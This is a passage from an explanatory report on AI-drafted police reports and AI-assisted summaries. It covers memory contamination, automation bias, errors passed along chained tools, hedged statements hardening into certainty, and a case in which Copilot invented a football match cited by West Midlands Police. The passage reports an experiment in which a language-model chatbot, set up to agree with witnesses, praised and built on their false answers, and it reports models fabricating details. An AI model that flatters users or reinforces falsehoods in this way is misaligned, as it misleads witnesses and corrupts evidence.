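Officers can also check a draft against their own memory, but reading the draft may change that memory. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper for the ACLU, argues that the body-camera recording and the officer's memory are two separate pieces of evidence. If the officer starts from a draft based on the recording, their memory may no longer be separate evidence, because the draft has altered it.

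A microphone can pick up speech that the officer did not notice, and an officer who reads that speech in the draft might come to remember hearing it. Stanley worries that such speech could also be used to justify a search after the fact, when the officer had no lawful reason for it at the time.

Researchers have found experimental evidence that a chatbot can create false memories. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute video of an armed robbery and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group went straight to the memory test. The other three first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of these groups answered in a survey, one with a scripted chatbot, and one with a chatbot that used a language model.

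One misleading question was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car". The robbers had arrived on foot. If a participant said yes, the language model praised the answer, repeated the false detail and added that the camera had probably captured the vehicle. The researchers had instructed the model to agree with participants and reinforce their answers.

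The memory test measured how many of the five false details participants had accepted, both straight afterwards and a week later:

| Group | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language model | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% is an average of 1.82 false memories out of a possible five, though Chan and colleagues sometimes describe it as the share of users who were misled. The language model's users had more than three times as many false memories as the control group at first, but less than twice as many after a week, because the control group's memories also got worse. The language model's users were still more confident in their false memories than the control group was.

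The results apply only partly to officers. The researchers wrote the false details and set the model up to reinforce them, which a drafting tool does not normally do. The participants had watched a short video, whereas an officer has taken part in the events, spoken to the people involved and perhaps made notes. The closest parallel is software that interviews the officer aloud before writing the report. If it asked "Which hand was the knife in?" when there had been no knife, and then built on the answer, it would be acting much like the chatbot in the experiment. Reading a finished draft is more passive, and no published experiment seems to have measured how it affects officers' memories.

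Research with pilots offers some evidence about professionals. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots in simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. An officer might similarly remember a bulge in a jacket because the report describes a search for a weapon.

Officers may also forget which details came from the software. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people thought of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and wrote a sentence about each, doing each step either alone or with a chatbot. About a week later, they correctly remembered where an idea came from 92.4% of the time when they had done both steps alone, 64.0% when they had supplied the idea and the chatbot had written the sentence, and 37.7% when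 the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence.

An officer who rewrites an invented detail is much like a participant who wrote up the chatbot's idea. Rewriting may encourage closer reading, but it could also make the detail feel more like the officer's own observation by the time of a trial. The comparison is imperfect because the participants were remembering who had thought of an idea, while an officer can also draw on memories of the event.

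A later article from the ACLU of North Dakota seems to go too far in describing the contamination of memory as not even theoretically solvable. An officer could record an account of the events before seeing the draft. The draft might still change the officer's memory later, but lawyers would have the earlier account to compare with the draft.

### Hearing the words in the transcript

A transcript can influence what people hear in an unclear recording, so listening to the recording again is a less independent check than it seems. In 2011 the phonetician Helen Fraser and colleagues published an experiment with an emergency call from a New Zealand murder case. A detective believed an indistinct passage contained a confession. Listeners tended not to hear the confession on their own, but many heard it once the researchers suggested the words.

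The effect is a form of priming, in which earlier information changes how people interpret what they perceive next. It happens because listening always involves some prediction. When sounds are ambiguous, listeners use context to choose between possible words, and a transcript provides very specific context. Listeners don't notice that they are guessing, because they feel they are hearing the words.

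This research applies fairly directly to police review, because officers and supervisors may play poor audio with the draft or transcript in front of them. In the Australian test of Draft One, if the woman's "no threats" had been faint, a reviewer who had just read about earlier threats might have missed the "no" and taken the recording as confirmation. Priming should matter much less when the speech is clear. An officer who took part in the conversation may also remember what the person meant, but a supervisor has no such memory.

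### What a signature shows

Some officers must sign a report and declare under penalty of perjury that it is accurate. According to Rude Vulture's *Police increasingly using Generative AI to Write Police Reports Despite Great Dangers*, Daniel Clark, a senior prosecutor in King County, Washington, warned that despite this declaration some AI errors would be "so small that they will be missed in review."

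A signature identifies who is responsible for a report and shows that the officer has adopted its contents, but it is much weaker evidence that the officer checked them. Draft One requires a signature on every draft, so officers sign whether they replayed the whole recording or only skimmed the first paragraph.

The requirement might still make officers more careful, but experiments on accountability give limited support for this. Mosier and colleagues made some pilots more accountable for their performance and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors. However, the researchers found this pattern after the experiment, and conscientious pilots may have been more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants the chance of a bonus for accuracy, which also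 made no meaningful difference, although the bonus was only 75 pence and went to the top 10%.

Instructions to check had similarly little effect in the experiment with student pairs. Skitka told some students that they *could* verify the aid's instructions and others that they *must*. The first group averaged 3.84 commission errors out of six and the second 3.31, a difference that was not statistically significant. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen did not help. A third group learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes, and averaged 2.59 commission errors. But this training did not reduce omission errors, so officers who have learned to question a draft's contents may still miss what it leaves out.

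### Absurd sentences as a test

Axon has a more direct way to check whether officers read their drafts. A department can set Draft One to insert silly sentences at random, such as one about a flying squirrel entering the scene, and the officer has to find and remove them. According to Stanley, Axon's chief executive conceded that most agencies said they would not use the feature.

Missing the squirrel is good evidence that an officer did not read the draft properly, but finding it is only weak evidence that the officer checked the draft's accuracy, because a reader can recognise the absurdity without consulting the recording or remembering the incident. Suppose 90 of 100 officers read their drafts to the end, and 20 of those also compare them with the recording. All 90 will find the squirrel, but only the 20 are well placed to notice that the draft includes a remark about the weather that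 the witness never made.

The results from Beck and colleagues also suggest that how well people catch easy errors is a poor guide to how well they catch difficult ones. Participants caught 82% of wrong digits but missed more than two thirds of the errors they could detect only by applying a rule.

The insertions could still help by reminding officers that drafts can be wrong. Findings differ on how much early experience with a system affects later checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence that first interactions strongly shape behaviour. But in the emissions experiment, participants who began with three wrong suggestions caught no more of the later errors than those who began with three correct ones. The researchers did not tell participants that the first three were wrong. An officer who finds a squirrel knows it is an error, but also knows that Axon put it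 there on purpose, so finding it does not show how often the software makes real mistakes.

A better test would insert plausible errors, such as a different street name or a slightly altered quotation, and record how many the officer corrected. The software would then have to remove any the officer missed, since otherwise the test could put false evidence in a case file.

### When reviewers do catch errors

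The laboratory results may well overstate the problem for officers. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their work. Three other studies with experts and realistic tasks did find bias, but their evidence was much weaker.

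Knowing what happened can help a reader catch errors in a draft, as doctors' experience with AI-written notes shows. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists describe software that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care. It also wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology note after a patient had talked about having cancer. The second error is much more plausible than the first, but the cardiologists caught both. A police officer who never drew his gun should likewise notice if a draft says he did.

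Review can remove a large share of errors. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The remaining errors were still serious enough to affect a patient's care.

Police have caught errors too. ADA's users logged the invented descriptions and times in its drafts, and Australian police found the false threat in their test. In Lafayette, Indiana, one officer wrote of Axon's Form One, "I know it has inaccuracies that I will have to edit", according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier*. So officers can detect subtle errors as well as absurd ones, but the proportion they catch is unknown because nobody logs the errors they miss. Officers testing a new tool are looking for faults, and may check more carefully than they would after a year of routine use.

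Experience only partly protects people from accepting wrong suggestions, even on familiar tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

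An officer at the scene has an advantage over those radiologists, who had to interpret an image without knowing the answer. The officer knows whether he used force or found a knife, and should be good at catching errors about those facts. He is less likely to remember whether a witness said "took" or "knocked" when describing what happened to her phone, and he did not see the events she described.

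## How an error survives as records are copied, summarised and passed on

Once an officer has signed a draft, the record goes to people who have only the file. The British tool ADA invented clear weather and an unobstructed view of two people in a draft witness statement. Suppose the officer had missed this and the witness had signed the statement. An investigator summarising the case might then write that the witness "had a clear view", without saying which statement this came from or that software had drafted it. If the witness had said she thought one of the people was her neighbour, the summary might say that she identified him. A busy prosecutor might decide on the charge from the summary alone. If a detective later copied "good visibility" into an intelligence report, a reader who found it in both documents might think that two people had noticed the weather.

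Officers copied and summarised one another's reports long before language models existed, and they made the same kinds of mistake. But a model can rewrite a document in seconds, so a file may now contain much more rewritten text, often with no sign of where a sentence came from.

### Who wrote which sentence

In 2025 EFF obtained records from police departments that used Axon's Draft One and found that a finished report usually did not show which parts the software had written. Draft One did not keep its first draft or the officer's later edits. Axon's product manager for generative AI told a round table that this was deliberate, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

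Another Axon representative argued that officers who use a word processor do not save every draft either. EFF replied, convincingly, that a Draft One report has two authors, whereas a typed report has one. If a Draft One report includes the phrase "made a threatening gesture", the officer may have seen the gesture, or the model may have inferred it from the conversation. A year later, the officer may not remember whether the phrase was an eyewitness observation or the model's guess.

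Draft One's logs recorded when an officer requested a draft, signed the acknowledgement or changed the settings, but departments could not export a list of all the reports that involved the software. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months, but only because each one contained a disclosure that staff could search for. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, had no such disclosure to search for and told EFF that they could not produce a list.

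When someone discovers a fault in a report-writing tool, a list of the reports written with it helps a police department find and recheck the affected ones. Axon told police in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that had let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread drafts at least three times. Axon itself tracked which reports used Draft One, and eventually exported the data for Frederick.

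Even when an officer discloses using AI, a reader may still not know whether the officer or the software wrote a given statement. In one of the Maricopa County cases, a note on the narrative said that the content came solely from the officer's account, but the original account was not attached. According to ABC15, the court commissioner wrote that he could not meaningfully weigh whether the officer or the software had written the allegations.

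People can also mistake the source of information before it reaches a report. Calder and colleagues quote a letter in which the chief constable of West Midlands Police explained that the force had thought its information about a non-existent football match came from Google, when it came from Copilot.

### What Axon has changed

Some of EFF's findings are now out of date. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes a usage report that covers all of a department's users and an option to keep original drafts. Police1 reported that Axon had announced this option for December 2025, just before a California law requiring police to preserve original drafts took effect.

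The option is off by default and available only in the United States. It saves the draft from before the officer began editing, but not the versions in between. A lawyer could compare the saved draft with the final report to see which sentences the officer added, removed or changed. New log entries also record when someone downloads or deletes a saved draft.

The saved draft still does not always show where a fact came from. Draft One now analyses the transcript and suggests details the officer could add, and the officer can type or dictate answers before the software writes anything. The log shows that the officer gave answers, but the system does not store them. If a saved draft mentions a knife and nobody on the recording does, the officer may have added it or the model may have invented it, and the draft would look the same in both cases.

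An officer using Axon's software can delete the header or footer that discloses the use of AI, although the log will still show it. The officer can also copy up to half of a draft, 250 characters at a time, before the software prompts for a signature. If a department sets drafts to be kept only as long as the evidence, the software deletes a draft once all the recordings behind it are gone, even if the report remains on file. Axon advises against this setting for departments that keep reports longer than recordings.

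Axon could already compare drafts with final reports before it offered this option. In June of that year, Axon (2025) told agencies in one of its programmes that a language model would assess the changes between the draft and the submitted report, and that Axon would store the results. These assessments could help Axon improve its product, but a defence lawyer would need the draft itself.

### When one tool's output feeds the next

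Calder and colleagues call it *tool chaining* when the output of one AI tool becomes the input of another. A speech recogniser might produce a transcript, a second model might turn it into a witness statement, and a third might summarise that statement for a prosecutor.

An error can pass through such a chain even if every later tool works perfectly. Once ADA's invented weather is in the statement, a summary that repeats it is faithful to its source. Software that compares the summary with the statement will find no discrepancy, because the clear weather appears in both. Only a comparison with the interview would reveal the fabrication.

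Calder and colleagues warn that the combined effect of chained tools is hard to estimate, and that people may not know tools have been chained, especially across organisations. For example, an officer might put a witness's words through Google Translate and then ask a language model to write the statement. A prosecutor who received the signed English statement might not know that either tool had been used.

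*Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) examined a chain in which an AI system interviewed a person, extracted the information into a structured form and then answered readers' questions. Each transition lost or distorted some information. The structured form did not adequately separate what the person said from what the system inferred, so the answers presented both with equal confidence. A police database with a "weapon" field could have a similar problem if it had nowhere to record that the witness was unsure or that the word came from a model.

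An officer in the middle of the chain may not have access to the recording. By default, a new role in Axon's evidence system lets people read transcripts, and so use Draft One, but not play recordings. Unless the department changes this setting, they can check a draft only against the transcript, and if the speech recogniser transcribed a word wrongly, the same error will probably appear in both.

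Adding another AI step to review the text may not help much. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) measured how much information models added when they revised answers up to five times. Almost all of the gain came from the first revision, even when a model revised a different model's answer. This suggests that running a police report through a chatbot three times does not amount to three checks. However, the test used questions rather than police records, and a model that could consult the recording would have new information to work with.

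### What repeated rewriting does to facts

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had language models translate short English texts into another language and back for up to 100 rounds. One text was a news report about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. In the translated version after ten rounds through Thai, a bus was fined $50,000 because a large rock had fallen off it. After fifty rounds, the bus was receiving compensation and the report included an explosion.

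The researchers broke each rewritten text into individual statements and had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check what share of them the original supported. That share fell slowly when a single model translated back and forth between English and French, and much faster when Thai was involved. In the most complicated tests, which mixed several languages and models, the original supported only about 5% to 8% of the statements after ten rounds and 4% after a hundred.

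These figures are weak evidence of how fast a police record would degrade. Each round in the complicated tests involved three or five translations, so ten rounds meant at least thirty, whereas police would usually translate an interview once. The models were also small and are now old. Rephrasing in English without translation caused a steadier loss. Stricter instructions and a lower model temperature each reduced the damage. At almost zero temperature, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed about the same.

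A newer experiment more closely resembles how people pass on summaries. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news article about library renovations and asked it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then did the same with the result, and so on for 100 steps. The researchers tracked 26 details from the article and repeated the whole chain 100 times. On average, 8.8 details survived, and the text shrank to about 50 words.

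The name of the city survived every rewrite, and sums of money usually did too. But about half of the hedged language, such as a councilman's remark that the budget was "likely to increase", was gone after a single rewrite. Quotations and percentages also disappeared quickly. When the researchers asked the model at the end to write a version for a human reader, the lost details did not come back.

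The model was told to share the important parts, so it was bound to leave some things out, as people do when they summarise a case. Most of the loss happened within the first 20 steps. The early steps are the most relevant to police, because a file goes through perhaps half a dozen handovers rather than a hundred. The details lost first are also ones that lawyers need. "A man threatened her outside the shop" keeps the event and the place, but a prosecutor might want to know that a neighbour only thought she heard the threat, and what words she heard.

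Readers did not necessarily notice the loss. In follow-up experiments, people rated the text that had passed through the chain as more credible and polished than the original, but remembered fewer facts from it.

### How "may have" becomes "did"

A summary can keep every fact and still change how certain the facts sound. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of them chosen because they contained expressions of doubt or similar wording. They used another model to judge whether each paraphrase sounded more certain than the original. Depending on the model, 24% to 38% of the paraphrases changed the level of certainty. Four of the five models raised it more often than they lowered it.

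When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased its own output, 20% of the sentences were worded with more certainty than the original after one round, and 40% were after five. Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27% of the medical sentences, compared with 29% for the much smaller Haiku.

The rates were much lower, at 2% to 5%, when models worked on the whole findings section of a radiology report instead of a single sentence. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) found a less reassuring result. They marked 9,184 phrases in clinical documents that showed how certain a doctor was, such as "possible" or "cannot exclude", and asked three models to write summaries for the next clinician or versions for patients. With only basic instructions, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and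 turned about two in five of the phrases into definite statements.

Belem and colleagues counted every sentence they could match between the original and the new version, including many that expressed no doubt in the original. Du and colleagues counted only the phrases they had marked. The second measure is more useful for a police file, where it matters whether a statement such as "I think it was him" keeps its doubt. However, both studies used medical or scientific texts, and nobody seems to have run the same test on witness statements.

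Telling the model to preserve certainty only partly helps. In the tests on scientific sentences, the instruction made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, but the models still changed the certainty of roughly 40% of the sentences. At a lower temperature they made more changes, and most of the additional ones were towards greater certainty. A low temperature did protect facts in the translation experiment, and Axon has said that it turned down the "creativity dial" on Draft One, its police software. The same setting could make the model more likely to drop a witness's doubts, though this has yet to be tested on Draft One.

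Models can make a text less certain as well as more certain. In another part of their study, Ghafouri and Ferrara started with ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely sure. After 100 steps, all ten had converged on a similar, moderately confident tone. The tentative versions had become firmer and the most assertive ones milder. Either change could mislead a prosecutor. For example, a witness who is quite sure that the man was not her neighbour could come across as having some doubt.

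### How one examiner's conclusion influences the next

People also make errors when they know what an earlier examiner concluded. In 2004 an FBI fingerprint examiner matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert confirmed the match. All four were wrong, and the FBI withdrew its identification after Spanish police matched the print to another man.

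Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist who studies forensic experts, and his colleagues described two ways such errors spread. In a *bias cascade*, irrelevant information passes from one stage of an investigation to the next, for example when a detective tells the laboratory that the suspect has confessed. In a *bias snowball*, the influence also grows, because each biased conclusion becomes a reason to believe the next one. A fingerprint examiner who knows about the confession may be more inclined to see a match, and an eyewitness who hears about the match may become more confident in identifying the suspect. A prosecutor then sees a confession, a fingerprint match and an eyewitness identification that all seem to agree.

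In an experiment published in 2006, Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron showed five experienced examiners a pair of prints and told them it was the pair from the Mayfield case. In fact, each examiner had judged that same pair a match about five years earlier. This time, three said the prints did not match, one said there was not enough information to decide, and one stood by the original decision. Five people are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the suggestion was unusually strong.

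An AI-written case summary could start a cascade in the same way. An officer who reads in it that CCTV shows the suspect leaving the shop has been told who the figure is before watching the blurred footage.

Giving a case to someone new may help to stop an error from persisting. Moa Lidén, Minna Gräns and Peter Juslin gave Swedish judges written cases in which either they or a colleague had decided to detain the suspect before trial. The judges leaned more towards guilt when they had made the detention decision themselves. A new judge has no earlier decision to defend. But the same team also found that police asked more questions that presumed guilt when a suspect had been apprehended, so an arrest can influence an interview. A new judge who reads the same false sentence in the file also has no more reason to doubt it than the previous judge had.

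### Why three checks may work no better than one

A report may pass an officer, a sergeant and a prosecutor before it reaches court. Suppose that each of them catches half of the errors, and that what one person misses has no connection with what the others miss. Of 1,000 errors, 500 would get past the officer, 250 would get past the sergeant and 125 would get past the prosecutor, so 12.5% would survive:

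0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

Now suppose that all three miss the same errors. The officer catches 500 and the other two find nothing more, so half of the errors survive. The second and third checks only give a misleading impression of care.

Real checks probably fall between these extremes, because some errors are harder to notice than others. If half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reader catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, a single reader would still catch half of the errors overall. After three readers, 0.1% of the easy errors and 72.9% of the hard ones remain, which is 36.5% of the total. Almost all of the surviving errors are hard ones, such as a plausible sentence about the weather.

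### Copies that look like confirmation

False corroboration occurs when a reader treats several records from the same source as independent support. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much difference this can make.

Suppose a detective thinks the odds that a man was carrying a gun are 1 to 10, or about 9%. A report then says that he was. The strength of this evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting such a report if the man had a gun, divided by the probability of getting it if he did not. If the ratio is 5, the detective should multiply the odds by 5:

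(1/10) × 5 = 5/10, a probability of 33%

If a second report has the same strength and is independent of the first, the detective should multiply by 5 again:

(1/10) × 5 × 5 = 25/10, a probability of 71%

But if the second report is a copy of the first, it would exist whether or not the man had a gun. Its likelihood ratio, given the first report, is 1, so the probability stays at 33%. A detective who mistakes the copy for independent evidence will think the man probably had a gun when, on the evidence, he probably did not. If the detective makes the same mistake with a second copy, the detective's estimate rises to 93%.

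Language models can make copies harder to recognise. When an officer pastes a paragraph from one report into another, the identical wording shows that it was copied. A model that summarises the same paragraph may change most of the words, so the result looks like a separate account.

Calder and colleagues point out that officers' statements about the same incident are often formulaic already, and a model could make them nearly identical. A defence barrister could then suggest that two officers had colluded, even though each had given an honest account and the matching phrases came from the software.

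Draft One can also combine several transcripts, including ones from other officers' cameras, into a single narrative, according to its product card. Suppose only Officer Reed's camera picked up a remark about a gun, and Officer Shah used Reed's footage as well as her own. If Shah's first-person report mentions the remark and she does not remove it, it will look to a prosecutor as if both officers heard it. If the speech recogniser misheard the remark, both reports will contain the same error. By default, officers can use only recordings assigned to them, but a department can let them use any recording they have permission to access.

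A model that searches a file for passages that support each other would probably find a paraphrased copy particularly easily, because the copy agrees with the original on nearly everything. To avoid counting the copy as support, the model or its user would need information about where each passage came from, which police records often lack.

### When a handover removes an error

A new reader sometimes catches what earlier ones missed. In one of the Maricopa County cases, the court commissioner noticed that, according to the police narrative itself, there had been no specific threats and the woman had not moved towards the alleged victim. He found no probable cause for felony assault. A reader can tell from the text alone when the facts in a report do not support the allegation. An invented detail that fits the rest of the story is much harder to find without going back to the source.

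Access to the original matters more for catching an error than the number of readers. Spanish police corrected the FBI's mistaken identification of Mayfield because they compared the print from Madrid with other people's prints instead of reviewing the FBI's reasoning. In a police file, the original may be a recording. Draft One shows the officer the transcript and video beside the draft, but a prosecutor who receives only the pasted text can't check it against them. Sometimes the quickest check is to ask the witness an open question, such as what the weather was like, without first reading out the statement.

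Defence lawyers also have a reason to look for errors that police and prosecutors may not have. Calder and colleagues argue that if a model invents evidence in a draft statement, the police should list that draft among the unused material, even when an officer has corrected the final version. The defence could then see what had changed. But disclosing the draft can harm an honest witness, because a lawyer might use the invented sentence to suggest that she had changed her story, although she never said it. Good provenance records would protect her by showing that the sentence came from the software.

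Many cases get very little of this scrutiny. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, expects AI-assisted reports to particularly affect misdemeanours and low-level felonies, which get little further investigation or review by a grand jury, the citizens who decide whether to approve serious charges. England and Wales have an even shorter process for some minor offences, the Single Justice Procedure, in which one magistrate decides the case from the papers in a closed court. If the defendant does not respond, the magistrate may have no other account to compare with the prosecution's.

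## The football match that never took place: West Midlands Police, 2025–2026

On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham, with no away supporters in the ground. Three weeks earlier Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises the city council on event safety, had recommended giving the visiting club no tickets, on the advice of West Midlands Police. In a later report defending that advice, the force mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham United that Microsoft's Copilot had fabricated.

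Because the ban was a public-safety decision rather than a prosecution, the police did not have to prove that anyone had committed an offence, and no defendant had a right to see their material. But a committee of MPs, the police inspectorate and the police watchdog have all investigated the case, so the public can see in far more detail than usual how one invented statement passed through a police force.

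### The search on 5 September

In a large British police operation, the gold commander sets the strategy, the silver commander turns it into a plan, and bronze commanders each run one part, such as intelligence.

On 5 September 2025 the force's intelligence manager asked Copilot about the last time Maccabi had played in the UK. He or she emailed the results the same day to the silver commander, who noted them in his plan. On 17 September the intelligence manager presented them at the operation's first gold meeting. Guildford (2026), then chief constable, set out this sequence in a letter to the MPs on 15 January.

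The email is therefore the earliest document known to contain the invented match. The force seems to have first shared the claim externally about seven weeks later, in a written report dated 23 October that the advisory group considered the next day. According to that report, Maccabi had played West Ham in the group stage of the Europa Conference League on 9 November 2023. Gizmodo reports that West Ham played the Greek team Olympiacos that day. Copilot may have attached the wrong opponent to a real fixture, though this is conjecture.

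Microsoft said it could not reproduce the result, which is only weak evidence against the force's account. Copilot's answer depends on the wording of the question, the web pages it finds and the version of the model, all of which could have changed in the four months before Microsoft commented. Its answers also usually vary even when these stay the same.

A Microsoft spokesperson added that Copilot links to its sources and encourages users to review them. Nobody appears to have published the intelligence manager's question or Copilot's full answer, so it is unclear what the links led to. The full answer might also show whether Copilot invented the match or repeated a mistake from a web page. A member of the force told inspectors the match was "an AI hallucination", which is the more likely explanation.

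### From the Dutch call to the ban

The force initially planned for Maccabi's supporters to attend. It changed its position after a video call on 1 October with Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, when there was serious disorder.

Nobody recorded the call, which was in English. A chief inspector from West Midlands took notes by hand and briefed the silver commander that day and the gold commander the next morning. He did not type the notes into an email until 9 October, and then disposed of the originals. Cooke, then the Chief Inspector of Constabulary, who reports on how well police forces work, could not establish exactly what the Dutch officers had said (*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, 2026).

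The Dutch officers' remark that they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again carried a lot of weight in Birmingham. They later confirmed the remark to MPs, but explained that they had meant the confrontation between Maccabi's supporters and local people, not just the supporters' behaviour. West Midlands Police did not ask police in Greece, Ukraine or Denmark, where Maccabi had played more recently. The Home Secretary told the Commons that those matches had gone more peacefully, in a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 14th January 2026* (2026).

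On 7 October the silver commander briefed the advisory group orally. Cooke found nothing materially inaccurate in that briefing, apart from a figure for burned Palestinian flags that another police representative had added. The next day the gold commander asked the group to review whether away supporters should attend. By then the national football policing unit was telling the Home Office that the group's "working assumption" was that they would not attend.

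On 9 October the group's chair asked the police for a clearer rationale because some people had challenged the proposal. The gold commander replied in a letter on 10 October that the Dutch had deployed 2,000 officers, that people had been thrown into the river, and that the disorder was well organised and aimed at Muslim communities. The Home Affairs Committee's report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concludes that some of the questionable information in this letter came from an AI search.

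Other officers briefed the group on 16 October. Cooke reviewed the recording and found that they did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies or its lack of balance. They also made none of the further errors that would appear in the written report, such as the West Ham match. The group confirmed its advice to exclude away supporters, and the chair wrote to Aston Villa later that day.

The Prime Minister publicly called the decision wrong, and the group arranged to meet again on 24 October. The chair described this meeting as "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue" and asked the police for a written report. The silver commander's report repeated errors from the letter of 10 October and added new ones, including the West Ham match.

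### Copilot's error and the exaggerations around it

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report. One was the West Ham match, and the other seven concerned events in Amsterdam:

| Claim in the written report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave a figure of 1,200 and said they had mentioned 5,000 for a match in Paris |
| More than 200 Maccabi fans had links to the Israeli armed forces | The force had merged several sources and presented the result as fact |
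| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individual Muslims and pro-Palestinians, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official Dutch reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report refers to a single assault on a driver; people also damaged other vehicles |
| They threw members of the public into the river | A pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown a Maccabi fan into a canal |
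| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

All seven claims made the disorder look worse or put more of the blame on Maccabi's supporters. If the force had only been careless, some of its errors would probably have made the supporters look better. Cooke concluded that the force had shown confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and accept evidence that fits an existing belief. He thought the bias affected how the force reached its recommendation and how strongly it argued for it. He found no evidence that antisemitism, political interference or malign intent had influenced individual officers.

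The West Ham error is different because it did not make Maccabi's supporters look dangerous. The sentence Cooke quotes gives an opponent, a competition and a date, but does not mention disorder. A biased reader had no particular reason to welcome it, so a failure to check is a more likely explanation than bias.

People were responsible for at least part of the exaggeration. The force's records of the Dutch call put the number of officers at about 2,000, as did the letter of 10 October. Two weeks later, the written report put it at 5,000. Guildford told MPs this was a "professional assumption".

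Copilot may have produced more than one of the eight errors. Cooke's letter, published on 14 January 2026, links only the West Ham match to Copilot. But in February the Home Affairs Committee reported that it had seen confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also originated in a Copilot query. Senior officers had repeated this information at meetings of the advisory group and in evidence to MPs. The committee did not specify which claims came from Copilot.

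The claim about the river shows how hard it is to tell which source an error came from. Copilot could have reversed the roles of attacker and victim when it summarised a web page. The chief inspector could have misunderstood the Dutch commanders, or someone could have misread a Dutch report. The chief inspector's original notes might have helped to settle which of these happened. Officers could have caught the error wherever it came from, because official Dutch reports that the force had assessed for its planning gave the correct version.

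### Why nobody caught the invented match

Anyone who looked up West Ham's results for November 2023 would have found that the match did not take place. The intelligence manager could have checked before sending the email, as could the silver commander, anyone at the gold meeting on 17 September, or the senior officers who approved the written report.

Guildford told MPs, in an account quoted by JOE, that an officer had first searched a system of intelligence reports on previous games, used by football officers across the country, and had found nothing relevant. This was another clue, though not proof, that the match had never happened, because a European match in London only two years earlier should have left some trace.

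The Metropolitan Police would have policed such a match. Karen Bradley, the committee's chair, asked in a Commons statement why nobody had telephoned them to find out how it had gone (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 26th February 2026*, 2026). Even someone with no doubts about the match would have had reason to call, because West Midlands Police was trying to learn how Maccabi's supporters behaved in Britain.

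The force had a dedicated intelligence structure that should have validated the material, but Cooke found that some of the information in the written report had not passed through that structure. Cooke also found that the bronze commander for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. The force therefore relied on material it had not properly checked.

This explains why the intelligence unit did not catch the error in October, but not how it got into the plan in September. The search result came from the intelligence manager, so the silver commander may reasonably have assumed that someone had already verified it. By late October the match had also appeared in an email, a plan and a briefing, which could have looked like confirmation although all three relied on the same search.

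The advisory group was the last check before the information could affect a decision. Its chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". But the group relied heavily on the police for advice about public order, and the Home Affairs Committee concluded that it had not challenged them enough. Cooke was more sympathetic to the group, and thought the force had argued so emphatically that members had little or no choice but to accept the ban.

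### The denials and the admission

In late November *The Sunday Times* reported that Dutch police disputed parts of the written report. On 24 November Jones (2025), the policing minister, wrote to Guildford to ask where the force's intelligence had come from and how confident he was in it.

Guildford appeared before the Home Affairs Committee on 1 December. He attributed the West Ham match to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he told the committee, "We do not use AI", and said an officer had found the match through Google. Bradley asked whether he meant Google's AI function. He answered that, as far as he had been told, it was just a Google search.

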